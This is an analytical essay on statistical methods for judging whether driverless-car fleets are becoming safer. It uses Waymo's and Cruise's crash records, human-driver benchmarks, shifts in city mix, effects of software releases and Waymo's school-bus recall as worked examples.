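The first three rows no longer require inference from disengagements or scrapes, but the comparison has weaknesses. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and it marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. The benchmark leaves out freeways and can't adjust for the time of day. Still, the serious-injury result would disappear only if the benchmark were more than six times too high, which seems unlikely.

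Deaths, by contrast, are too few to distinguish a fleet much safer than human drivers from one that is somewhat worse. The comparison is between two fatal crashes and an expected figure of three, which is rough because it counts deaths instead of crashes and covers every kind of road in the country. In January 2025 a crash involving several vehicles in San Francisco killed one person, and NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another car then ran him over. Waymo doesn't appear to have caused either crash. The company itself considers its mileage too low for a separate result on fatalities.

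More severe crashes have happened since June. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. In Phoenix in November, a speeding vehicle hit a Waymo stopped at an intersection, and the speeding vehicle's driver was reportedly in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

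As of late 2026, Waymo's mileage is enough to compare its serious-injury rate with that of human drivers, but not its fatality rate. There is good evidence that the serious-injury rate is low. But three serious-injury crashes over several years are too few to show whether that rate is falling, so they provide no evidence that the vehicles are becoming more reliable at avoiding such crashes.

### Why the human ratio doesn't carry over

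Waymo's figures also allow a check on premise 6. For human drivers in the benchmark, about 5.7 percent of injury crashes are serious or fatal. If the same share applied to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, about ten would be serious, and there would be a less than 1 percent chance of seeing three or fewer. The actual number is three. Using the human ratio to estimate serious crashes from minor ones would therefore have overestimated them for this fleet. The same method could underestimate them for another fleet.

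One reason is that automated vehicles have different kinds of crashes than human drivers do. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types in federal reports on automated vehicles with that in a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The study covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and uses a language model to sort the written descriptions into crash types. Because federal reports include far more minor incidents than police reports do, Jang accepted a difference only if it appeared under several definitions of a reportable crash.

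Two differences met that test. One was in crashes where a vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic. Their share of automated-vehicle crashes was 23 to 46 percent of their share of human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the figure was 19 to 56 percent. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle also rarely hit the other vehicle. It did so about 0.12 times for every time it was hit, compared with once for human drivers.

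The finding on turns is less certain because the federal data contain no independent record for checking how the language model classified them. Most of the driverless crashes involved Waymo vehicles, so the results may not apply to other companies. The mix of crashes also does not show how often they happen. A fleet could have an unusually small share of single-vehicle crashes because other drivers hit its vehicles so often.

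The ratio of injuries to crashes also depends on whether anyone is in the car. Jang found that about half of the driverless crashes involved an automated vehicle without passengers. In the sample used for this comparison, 28 percent of the driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 percent of the crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. If a company carried passengers for a larger share of its miles, its injuries per crash would probably rise even if its software and number of crashes stayed the same.

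Many reported crashes are very unlikely to injure anyone. Waymo estimates that in 41 percent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile an hour. Eliminating all of these collisions would greatly reduce the total but barely change the number of serious injuries.

Some dangerous behaviour doesn't appear in crash counts of any severity. In November 2026 the federal regulator began examining whether a software correction had kept Waymo's vehicles from driving past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the correction was fully deployed. The company's recall filing reported no collisions, but the same behaviour could kill a child who steps out from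 behind the bus.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

When severe events are too rare to count, an assessor can add other evidence, such as tests of a backup braking system or simulation results. Bayesian inference combines such evidence with road miles, but it needs a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, which few assessors could justify in detail. An assessor who picks a prior for mathematical convenience may introduce optimistic assumptions without intending to, and these can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures.

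Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the method takes the most pessimistic prior distribution consistent with them. In their 2019 and 2020 papers, Zhao and colleagues applied it to road testing with two beliefs:

- With probability θ, the vehicle already meets an engineering goal, a fatality rate of at most ε per mile.
- The rate can't be lower than some tiny value, because even perfect software can't prevent every tyre or engine failure.

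Their theorem identifies the worst prior for a claim that the true rate is at most p. It puts all the belief on just two rates, one that meets the goal and one that is too high. If there have been no deaths, the first is the goal itself, ε, and the second is barely above p, where a bad vehicle is hardest to expose by driving. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

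θ·exp(−εn) / [θ·exp(−εn) + (1 − θ)·exp(−pn)]

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal, ε, at a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts out 90 percent sure that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95 percent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, while one who starts out only 10 percent sure needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million miles for the same confidence.

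The obvious objection is that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. A 90 percent belief means odds of 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence from 69 million miles only has to raise the odds by a factor of about 2.1. Someone who doesn't already think a new vehicle is probably a hundred times safer than a human driver has little reason to accept the result.

Zhao and colleagues reply that any Bayesian calculation with so few failures depends heavily on its prior, and that their method at least reduces this dependence to a few explicit beliefs that others can challenge. The method also requires more miles when the initial belief is weak, hence the 476 million, and it never supports a claim stronger than the engineering goal, however far the fleet drives. They suggest basing the initial belief on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional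 methods, and on how often similar systems have proved sound.

This is a good defence of the calculation, but it doesn't explain what would justify a 90 percent belief. The researchers say that how to support strong enough beliefs still needs investigation. Simple backup systems may justify confidence that a car will stop when a sensor fails, but it is much harder to see how they could justify the same confidence that it will recognise every person it needs to stop for.

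By the theorem, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion for the same 90 percent belief, with the lowest possible rate at the researchers' value of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Under the most pessimistic prior, a good vehicle is now almost perfect, so the death looks like strong evidence of a bad one. This prior is too harsh if the count includes deaths that other drivers cause, as in Tempe, because even a perfect robotaxi can't prevent all of those. The assessor would have to raise the lowest possible rate or count only deaths to which the vehicle contributed.

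### Cruise in October 2023

A disengagement trend may be weak evidence about the risk of a severe event. For example, disengagements at Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, fell by about 7 percent a month from December 2017 to November 2019, one of the clearest declines in the California data. In October 2023, a human-driven car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. According to Understanding AI, the robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it, and it then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise suspended its operations that month.

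This single incident is enough to show that the system could start moving again after a collision with a person under the car. The earlier record could have missed this failure because a safety driver would normally have taken over after a collision during testing, so the vehicle would rarely have had a chance to pull over by itself. Thousands of disengagements for hesitant turns or badly placed cones would have contained no information about it.

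One event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, one incident is consistent with an expected number of such incidents over Cruise's driverless miles anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.6, a more than 200-fold range. The incident doesn't show that Cruise's vehicles injured people more often than human drivers did, or that the earlier fall in disengagements was false. The crash came four years after that record ended, and the software could have improved at ordinary driving throughout.

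Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and found that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths because driverless vehicles have covered few miles from which to estimate a death rate. But the tests cover only situations that have killed people in human-driven cars, so they could miss failures that human drivers rarely have and a robotaxi may.

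Correcting such a failure can create a different one. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made the software more cautious about moving after a crash because of what happened at Cruise.

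## Whether the operating conditions stayed the same

A fleet can also have fewer failures because it has moved to easier roads, a possibility that premise 3 rules out. Companies rarely keep conditions the same. They add cities, extend their hours and start driving on new kinds of road, so an analyst usually has to estimate how much of a trend comes from the change in conditions and how much from the vehicle.

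### The failure rate as a weighted average

Musa's 1993 paper *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* defines the operational profile as a set of alternatives, only one of which can occur at a time, and the probability of each. For a driverless fleet, the alternatives might be kinds of road, and the probability of each would be its share of the miles driven. The profile can change a lot while the operational design domain stays the same.

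If pₖ is the share of miles driven in condition k, and λₖ is the number of events per thousand miles in that condition, the fleet's overall rate is

λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + …

Repairs change the λₖ, and decisions about where and when to drive change the pₖ. The overall rate combines the two.

Suppose the invented fleet never changes its software and has 0.44 events per thousand miles in cities and 0.04 on freeways. City driving makes up 90 percent of its first 100,000 miles. The company then starts selling airport trips, and the city share falls to 60, then 40, then 20 percent.

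| Miles driven | City share | Expected city events | Expected freeway events | All events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100,000 | 90% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 100,000–200,000 | 60% | 26.4 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| 200,000–300,000 | 40% | 17.6 | 2.4 | 0.20 |
| 300,000–400,000 | 20% | 8.8 | 3.2 | 0.12 |

The totals are 40, 28, 20 and 12. The fall is real, and a trend test would detect it, but the failure rate would return to 0.40 if the company dropped its airport trips.

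The overall failure rate can also rise while the vehicle becomes more reliable. Suppose the city share rises from 20 percent to 40, 60 and 90, while repairs lower both the city rate and the freeway rate to 80, 65 and finally 50 percent of their original values. The overall rate then rises from 0.12 to 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20, an increase of two thirds, even though the rate on each kind of road has halved. This may well be the more common case, since most developers start somewhere easy and work up to harder places. If a company's failure rate falls during such a progression, the fall is stronger evidence of improving reliability than it looks.

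### Separate rates and a fixed profile

The simplest remedy is to calculate a separate rate for each condition, which statisticians call stratifying. In the airport example, the city rate would be 0.44 in all four blocks and nobody would see any growth. The analyst can also combine the separate rates again using weights that stay the same throughout the record:

λ*(t) = w₁λ₁(t) + w₂λ₂(t) + …

With equal weights for cities and freeways, the unchanged vehicle's rate is 0.24 in every block. The improving vehicle's rate falls from 0.24 to 0.19, 0.16 and 0.12, a halving that its raw curve did not show.

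Both methods need the miles driven in each condition as well as the events, and companies seldom publish mileage in that much detail. Both also split the data into small groups. In the last block of the airport example, the fleet drives only 20,000 city miles and has about nine events there, which is consistent with a city rate anywhere from 0.21 to 0.85 events per thousand miles. Splitting the city miles again by day and night, and by wet and dry, would leave two or three events in a typical group.

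If the categories are too broad, though, conditions can change within them. A fleet that moves from a city's centre to its suburbs, for example, stays in the category "city driving". Weighting also can't produce an early failure rate for a condition the fleet only met later. If the fleet first drove in snow in the third block, the analyst has to leave snow out of the trend.

The choice of weights can determine whether the overall failure rate rises or falls. Suppose an update lowers the city rate from 0.44 to 0.30 but raises the freeway rate from 0.04 to 0.10. With 90 percent of the weight on cities, the overall rate falls from 0.40 to 0.28. With 20 percent on cities, it rises from 0.12 to 0.14. Whether the vehicle has become more reliable therefore depends on where its passengers travel, so the analyst should state the profile along with the result.

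### Waymo's injury crashes up to September 2025

Waymo's published crash rates are a useful test case because the company added cities over time. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million rider-only miles over 7.14 million miles to October 2023, against a human benchmark of 2.80. Waymo later gave a rate of 0.74 and a benchmark of 3.97 for 127 million miles, a total that CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) dates to September 2025. Waymo's rate had risen by 80 percent and the benchmark by 42 percent, which would suggest that both Waymo's vehicles and human drivers had become less safe if operating conditions had stayed the same.

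The early rate works out to only three crashes over 7.14 million miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, cites the published version of the same paper, which reports an 80 percent reduction against the benchmark instead of the preprint's 85 percent. The 80 percent figure implies four crashes and a rate of about 0.56, so the two versions differ by one crash.

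The definition of an injury crash also changed. According to Waymo's release notes, since October 2024 staff have read the case materials and counted reported injuries of unknown severity, which the older method missed. A later correction to one of the data files shows that this change added eight crashes to the data through July 2024. Waymo had driven fewer than 50 million miles by then, so the wider definition added at least 0.16 crashes per million miles.

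The mix of cities also changed. The benchmarks in the early paper imply that about 74 percent of the miles were in Phoenix, 25 percent in San Francisco and 1 percent in Los Angeles. By September 2025, the shares of all miles to date were 44, 31 and 20 percent, with another 5 percent in Austin. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 0.58 in Phoenix and about 0.9 in both San Francisco and Los Angeles, so driving a smaller share of miles in Phoenix raises the average even if each city's rate stays the same. Applying the September 2025 city rates to the early mix gives an overall rate of 0.66 instead of 0.74. The change in mix therefore explains about 0.08 of the rise, or about a quarter if the early rate was 0.41 and a little under half if it was 0.56.

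Chance could easily explain the remaining difference. At a constant rate of 0.66 crashes per million miles, a fleet would average 4.7 crashes over 7.14 million miles and would have three or fewer about 31 percent of the time. These figures are not good evidence that Waymo's vehicles got worse, and the early record is too short to show any improvement.

The mix of cities matters more for the benchmark, because human drivers' injury-crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Applying the later mix to the early city benchmarks raises the average from 2.80 to about 3.20. This calculation uses the later benchmark for Austin, which the early paper didn't cover. Applying the early mix to the later city benchmarks lowers the average from 3.97 to about 3.49. The change in mix therefore explains between a third and two fifths of the benchmark's rise from 2.80 to 3.97,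 depending on the calculation.

Most of the rest comes from San Francisco, where the benchmark went from 5.82 to 7.91. A likely cause is an adjustment that Waymo introduced in October 2024, which gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own vehicles drive most. The increase probably doesn't mean people there were driving worse, because the early paper used human crash data from 2022, and Waymo's files still had 2022 as their benchmark year in September 2025.

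### Waymo's injury crashes since September 2025

The rates on Waymo's safety page are cumulative averages, so they lag behind recent changes. The overall rate was 0.71 through December 2025, 0.71 through March 2026 and 0.67 through June. But each update also gives a rate and a mileage for every city. Multiplying them gives the number of crashes, and subtracting an earlier total from a later one gives the number between the two updates. In the four cities that appear throughout, Waymo had 94 injury crashes in 127.2 million miles through September 2025 and another 82 in the next 135.5 million.

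| Measure | Through September 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles, as driven | 0.74 | 0.60 | −18% |
| The same, reweighted to the earlier mix of cities | 0.74 | 0.58 | −22% |
| Waymo's crashes as a share of the human benchmark | 18.6% | 17.7% | −5% |

Waymo's rate falls slightly more if each city's share of the miles is held constant. Los Angeles has the highest rate of the four cities, and its share of the miles rose from 20 to 31 percent, which offset some of the improvement in the overall rate.

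The comparison with human drivers, however, suggests that driving conditions became easier in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate there fell from 0.88 to 0.48, the largest fall in any city with a substantial number of crashes. But for the new San Francisco miles, the human benchmark is about 5.6 crashes per million, compared with 7.9 for the older ones. The service has probably spread into quieter parts of the Bay Area, where any driver would crash less often. Reweighting by city can't detect this, because the whole Bay Area is one category.

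The subtraction assumes that Waymo hasn't revised its older figures. The Phoenix benchmark has moved down, up and down again by a few percent since September 2025, which suggests some revision. The 5 percent change in the last row is therefore rough. Even without revisions, none of the three changes is large enough to rule out chance. The 95 percent interval for the last one runs from a 30 percent fall to a 27 percent rise.

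### Human benchmarks matched by place and time

Waymo's location adjustment divides each area into small map cells. Analysts estimate the human crash rate in each cell, then average these rates, weighting each by the miles Waymo drives there. The result is the crash rate local human drivers would have if they spread their driving across the city the way Waymo does.

Comparisons also need to account for time of day. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (July 2026), Waymo says that human crash rates jump between midnight and 4 a.m., especially at weekends. The underlying study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, matched human driving to Waymo's by place, hour and day of the week. Matching raised the human crash rate to between 1.41 and 1.71 times that of the overall population, because Waymo does more of its driving in dense districts and late at night. Against this benchmark, Waymo's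 vehicles had 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 90 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

This kind of matching estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips. It is less suited to showing whether the vehicle has improved, because it uses human crashes to measure how hard the conditions are. Waymo attributes the late-night peak in human crashes to fatigue, darkness and impaired driving. A robotaxi doesn't get tired or drunk, so fatigue and impairment affect it only through other people on the road.

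Suppose a robotaxi has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, day or night, while human drivers have 3 by day and 9 by night. If the night share of the robotaxi's miles rises from 10 to 30 percent, the human benchmark for the same mix of miles rises from 3.6 to 4.8. The robotaxi's rate falls from 19 to 15 percent of the benchmark, so it appears to have improved by a quarter even though the vehicle hasn't changed. It could also appear to get worse without changing if it drove more on roads that are easy for people but hard for software, such as a familiar street with new roadworks.

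Waymo also has too few freeway miles for a useful comparison, so we can't yet tell from its published rates how a move like the one in the airport example would affect the failure rate.

### The Insurance Institute's comparison by city

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published an independent comparison of Waymo's driverless crashes with human drivers' crashes in the same metropolitan areas from 2021 to 2024. Teoh and colleagues counted Waymo crashes that may have been police-reportable and human drivers' crashes that were reported to police. They excluded freeways for both groups. The comparison covers 50 million driverless miles, based on Waymo's data, and 222 billion human-driven miles, based on federal highway statistics.

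| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

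IIHS's press release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the Austin sample is small. Because Waymo had only two crashes there, its true rate could be anywhere from 87 percent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

The overall reduction of 68 percent compares Waymo's crash rates averaged over Waymo's miles with human rates averaged over human miles. Los Angeles accounts for a far larger share of human driving than of Waymo's, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles barely changes the result, giving a reduction of 67 percent.

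The San Francisco result is more sensitive to the choice of conditions. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, which includes Oakland and other places where Waymo wasn't operating. For San Francisco County alone, Kusano and colleagues used a police-reported rate of 5.86 crashes per million miles, more than twice the 2.40 in the table. Against that benchmark, Waymo's rate would be 73 percent lower instead of 35 percent. Teoh and colleagues defend the wider area as a reasonable comparison that is easy to define, and an outside group has good reason to prefer a simple rule it can apply everywhere. But the wider area probably makes Waymo's driving in San Francisco look worse than it was.

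Waymo's cars and the human drivers drove in different conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. About 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of the human crashes. Nobody publishes mileage by speed limit or lighting for both groups, so the researchers couldn't correct for either.

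In their yearly figures, Waymo's rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, while Phoenix's share of the miles dropped from 71 to 52 percent. With the 2023 mix of cities held fixed, the fall is 38 percent instead of 33, so the change of cities doesn't explain it. The fall is still only about 1.6 standard errors from no change.

Dividing Waymo's crash rate by the human rate would make the trend less trustworthy in Phoenix. The number of human crashes there hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but the official estimate of miles driven fell from 24.3 billion to 19.8 billion, so the human crash rate rose by 22 percent. The researchers suspect the drop in mileage may be a data error or a change in state reporting. Waymo's own rate in Phoenix fell by 38 percent that year, while its rate relative to human drivers fell by 49 percent, and the extra improvement may be due only to the mileage estimate.

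### Conditions inside the intensity model

Instead of sorting miles into categories, an analyst can put the conditions into the model of failure intensity:

λ(t | z) = λ₀(t)·exp(β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …)

The z's, which statisticians call covariates, describe the driving conditions, such as whether the vehicle is in a city, at night or in the rain. Each β is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a condition multiplies the rate. In the airport example, city driving has a β of ln(0.44/0.04), or 2.4, because the vehicle has eleven times as many events per mile there. The baseline λ₀(t) is the rate that remains after allowing for the conditions, and in this example it would be flat. Min and colleagues' model of the California data allowed only for mileage, so its baseline includes the effect of any change in routes.

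Covariates need less data than separate categories do, because the model can estimate the effect of rain from every city at once. But it assumes that rain multiplies the failure rate by the same factor everywhere, both before and after every repair. It also can't separate the effects of things that always change together. If a company opens each new district on the day it installs a new release, the districts and the releases explain the events equally well. The invented fleet's block totals are an extreme case, because a steady move to freeways and a steady series of repairs both fit them perfectly.

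### Insurance prices for a new city

Insurers face the same problem when a robotaxi company enters a city where it has never driven, because they have to set a price before there are any local crashes. Jang's paper proposes a method and tries it on 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. It builds on credibility theory, which actuaries use when a customer's own record is too short to rely on. The estimate for a city is

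Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average rate)

The weight Z lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the city's mileage. It was 0.46 for Phoenix and 0.12 for Austin, so even Phoenix's estimate depends more on the average of all four cities than on its own crashes.

Jang then adds a measure of how similar two places are. The method divides seven cities into 5,239 hexagonal cells and describes each by its roads, junctions, population, land use and past fatal crashes. A small neural network turns each description into a point in a 32-dimensional space, and training pulls together cells with similar human crash rates. Averaging a city's cells gives one point, φ, for the city. The similarity of cities a and b is

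S = exp(−‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖² / 2ℓ²)

S is 1 for identical cities and approaches 0 as they become less alike, with ℓ chosen so that the median pair scores 0.5. Phoenix and Austin score 0.91, and San Francisco and Boston score 0.87. A forecast for Boston would therefore rely mostly on data from San Francisco.

Before any local driving, the model predicts 1.18 crashes per million miles for Boston (95 percent interval 0.14 to 8.3) and 0.68 for Miami (0.05 to 11.3). Such wide intervals are reasonable because data from four cities is a weak basis for predicting a fifth. The central predictions are harder to accept, because San Francisco's rate in the same data is 6.98 and no city's is below 2.9. The forecasts for new cities seem to leave out the roughly sixfold increase that the model attributes to the software label on nearly all the crashes.

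Jang estimated that Waymo drove 116 million miles in the period and split them among the cities by each city's share of all Waymo's miles through December 2025. This is a problem for the city rates because those shares include the years when the company drove mostly in Phoenix. The last column below instead splits the 116 million miles by each city's share from October 2025 to March 2026, which covers more than half of the period.

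| City | Crashes | Jang's crashes per million miles | Crashes per million miles with recent shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.90 | 4.2 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 6.98 | 6.8 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.23 | 5.4 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.15 | 5.9 |

With the recent shares, Austin no longer has the highest rate, and the highest rate is 1.6 times the lowest instead of 3.5 times. Much of the difference between cities that the model is meant to explain may come from assuming a fixed operational profile when it was changing.

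Jang tested the similarity measure by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. Models that let cities differ did far better than a single rate for all of them, but the version with the similarity measure did no better than one that treated every pair of cities as equally similar. In simulations where similarity did matter, Jang needed about twelve cities for an 80 percent chance of detecting the measure's advantage over a simpler measure of distance. The six covariates, including rain and the share of driving at night, also had no clear effects, as one would expect with only four cities.

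More cities will help with that, but the measure of how alike two places are is based on human crashes. Jang acknowledges that it could miss hazards particular to automated vehicles, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles. Two cities could therefore score as nearly identical and still differ in the situations that a robotaxi handles worst.

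## What each software release does to the evidence

The vehicle itself also changes over the course of a driving log, sometimes dozens of times in two years. Premise 4 is true only if these changes, taken together, lowered the failure rate. Because of the changes, miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about the version now on the road.

### Two assumptions about change

A constant-rate estimate, such as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death, treats every mile as a trial of the same vehicle, so it is valid only if the software doesn't change. A growth model allows the software to change, but only at each release and only through repairs. Analysts often merge these two assumptions into a vague idea that the system is "stable enough". A release that adds freeway driving along with ten corrections violates both assumptions.

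If nothing in the system changed between the first mile and the last, a falling failure rate must come from chance, the way failures were counted, or driving conditions, not from reliability growth. Analysts can use this as a check because the software is fixed within each release. Suppose 27 of the invented fleet's first 40 events came in the first half of one release's miles and 13 in the second half. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 percent of the time. Software repair couldn't explain it, so the analyst would have reason to ask whether routes or drivers' instructions changed during the release.

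Zhao and colleagues give one reason to assume a constant crash rate even when the software keeps changing. If a simple safety system makes the whole vehicle far more reliable than its learned driving software, the vehicle's crash rate might stay about the same as the driving software changes. They call this a first approximation, because each new version makes different mistakes for the safety system to catch.

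### The falling curve as a staircase

If each block of the invented fleet's log is one release, the fleet's failure intensity is constant within each release and changes only between releases. Under Crow's smooth power law, it instead falls from 0.18 to 0.165 events per thousand miles during the fourth release.

| Release | Events in 100,000 miles | Events per 1,000 miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
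| 1 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.29–0.54 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.28 | 0.19–0.40 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.12–0.31 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 |

The fall in the failure rate over all four releases is hard to attribute to chance, but none of the three steps between releases is more than 1.5 standard errors from no change. Release 4 could have done anything from lowering the rate by 73 percent to raising it by 29 percent. The log is therefore fairly good evidence that something improved over the two years, but it is poor evidence about the effect of any particular release.

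An analyst who wants the current rate can use only the miles driven on release 4, which give a rate of 0.12 with a wide interval. Pooling all four releases gives a narrower interval, 0.20 to 0.30, but the result is an average that includes three releases no longer in use. Pooling only the last two gives 0.16, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.23.

Pooling, like the cumulative average, can hide a bad release. Suppose release 5 has 4 events in its first 10,000 miles, or 0.40 per thousand miles. The pooled rate barely moves, from 0.250 to 0.254. Discarding the old miles gives an earlier warning, but the interval for release 5 alone is 0.11 to 1.02, which includes the earlier rate of 0.250, so the release may be no worse than the earlier ones.

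Jang takes a middle course in the insurance model, treating each release as a sudden change in risk and partly pooling the versions. In a simplified form of the model, the weight on a group's own record is

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

where N is its number of events and τ is the typical spread of the logarithms of the rates. Jang derives this weight for cities, but the same reasoning applies to releases. If τ is 0.5, meaning that releases typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6, release 4's twelve events get a weight of 0.75. Combining the logarithms of 0.12 and the overall average of 0.25 in that proportion gives an estimate of 0.14.

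Pulling a release's estimated failure rate towards the record of its predecessors is a sensible compromise if good and bad releases arrive in no particular order. If the programme is improving, the estimate lags behind. If a bad release follows safer ones and has had few events so far, the estimate understates its failure rate, which can mislead anyone deciding whether to withdraw it.

### Why retraining differs from removing one fault

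Retraining a neural network to repair fault i can change its behaviour in many other situations too, so the new intensity is closer to

λ_new = λ_old − φᵢ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …

where each Δ is the change in the failure rate in some other situation, and can be positive or negative. Suppose retraining removes the stop-sign fault, worth 0.10 events per thousand miles, but raises the rate in 1,000 other situations by 0.0001 each. The total doesn't change. The company would see the stop-sign failures disappear, while each of the new ones occurred about once in ten million miles.

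A correction can also have side effects without any retraining, because some parts of the software rely on others. For instance, improving the software's predictions of what other drivers will do changes the inputs to the part that decides when to yield.

Maps and sensors change as well as software. A new map can send a car into a lane that roadworks have closed, and new cameras can change what an unchanged program detects. Waymo operates more than one generation of its system, and its May 2026 recall over flooded roads covers both the fifth and the sixth (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). A single crash rate for such a fleet averages different vehicles, even if every car receives its software update on the same day.

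Vehicles usually don't all receive a release at once. Companies often send it to a few first, so the fleet's failure rate changes gradually rather than in a single step. If release 4 reached a quarter of the invented fleet each week, the fleet's expected rate would go from 0.20 to 0.18, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12, and one change would look like a month of steady repair.

### How Waymo compares a new release with the last one

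Before approving new software, Waymo estimates how often per mile the software does something undesirable, from needless slowing to collisions. According to *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023), the kinds of event that matter most in practice each occur fewer than about five to ten times in the data. If one kind of event occurred five times with both the old and new versions over the same distance, the new version's true rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the old version's to four times as high.

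Testing software on a fixed set of dangerous situations avoids having to wait for rare events on the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated tests in which another road user does something surprising and the vehicle has to react. The set for San Francisco and central Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios. Waymo compares its software's collisions and serious injuries with those of a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. It does this separately for 35 groups of scenarios, so that it can spot a weakness with cyclists, for example, even when the overall score is good.

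One new Waymo release scored lower than its predecessor in a group of scenarios where a pedestrian crosses in front of the vehicle. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new one braked earlier and harder, and had more simulated collisions. But its earlier braking changed when the model driver began to react, and measured against that driver, the two versions differed by only one collision. The new release still met Waymo's criteria, and the company judged its behaviour more cautious and did no further testing.

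That judgement is plausible, since passing close to a pedestrian leaves little margin for error. Two versions are hard to compare even in simulation, where the scenarios are identical. Here the new behaviour changed the encounter, and with it the human benchmark. The release would count as a regression by number of collisions, although someone who prefers early braking would call it an improvement.

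The tests can't give a crash rate either, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often each occurs on the road. The test set can also omit situations. When Waymo's staff reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when test drivers had taken over, they found that 106, about a quarter, matched no scenario in the existing set. They added scenarios for these, but a release tested before that review could have failed in any of those situations without its score changing.

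### The school-bus recall of December 2025

Waymo's school-bus recall is an example of a regression. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says its vehicles had long had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

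Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past it. This was the first event that Waymo later traced to the change. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

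A chart of crashes per mile would therefore have shown nothing unusual that autumn. The old features and the new prediction method each had a reasonable purpose, and the fault appeared only when they worked together.

### Whether the correction worked

Waymo's own citations are mildly encouraging evidence. The company received twelve in about seven weeks, or roughly 1.7 a week. At that rate, we would expect about four more in the roughly two and a half weeks of school between 17 November and the recall filing on 10 December. Waymo linked none to this behaviour. If the rate had not changed, chance would produce that result about 1 or 2 percent of the time, assuming citations are independent and reach the company promptly. But Waymo itself decided which incidents involved this behaviour.

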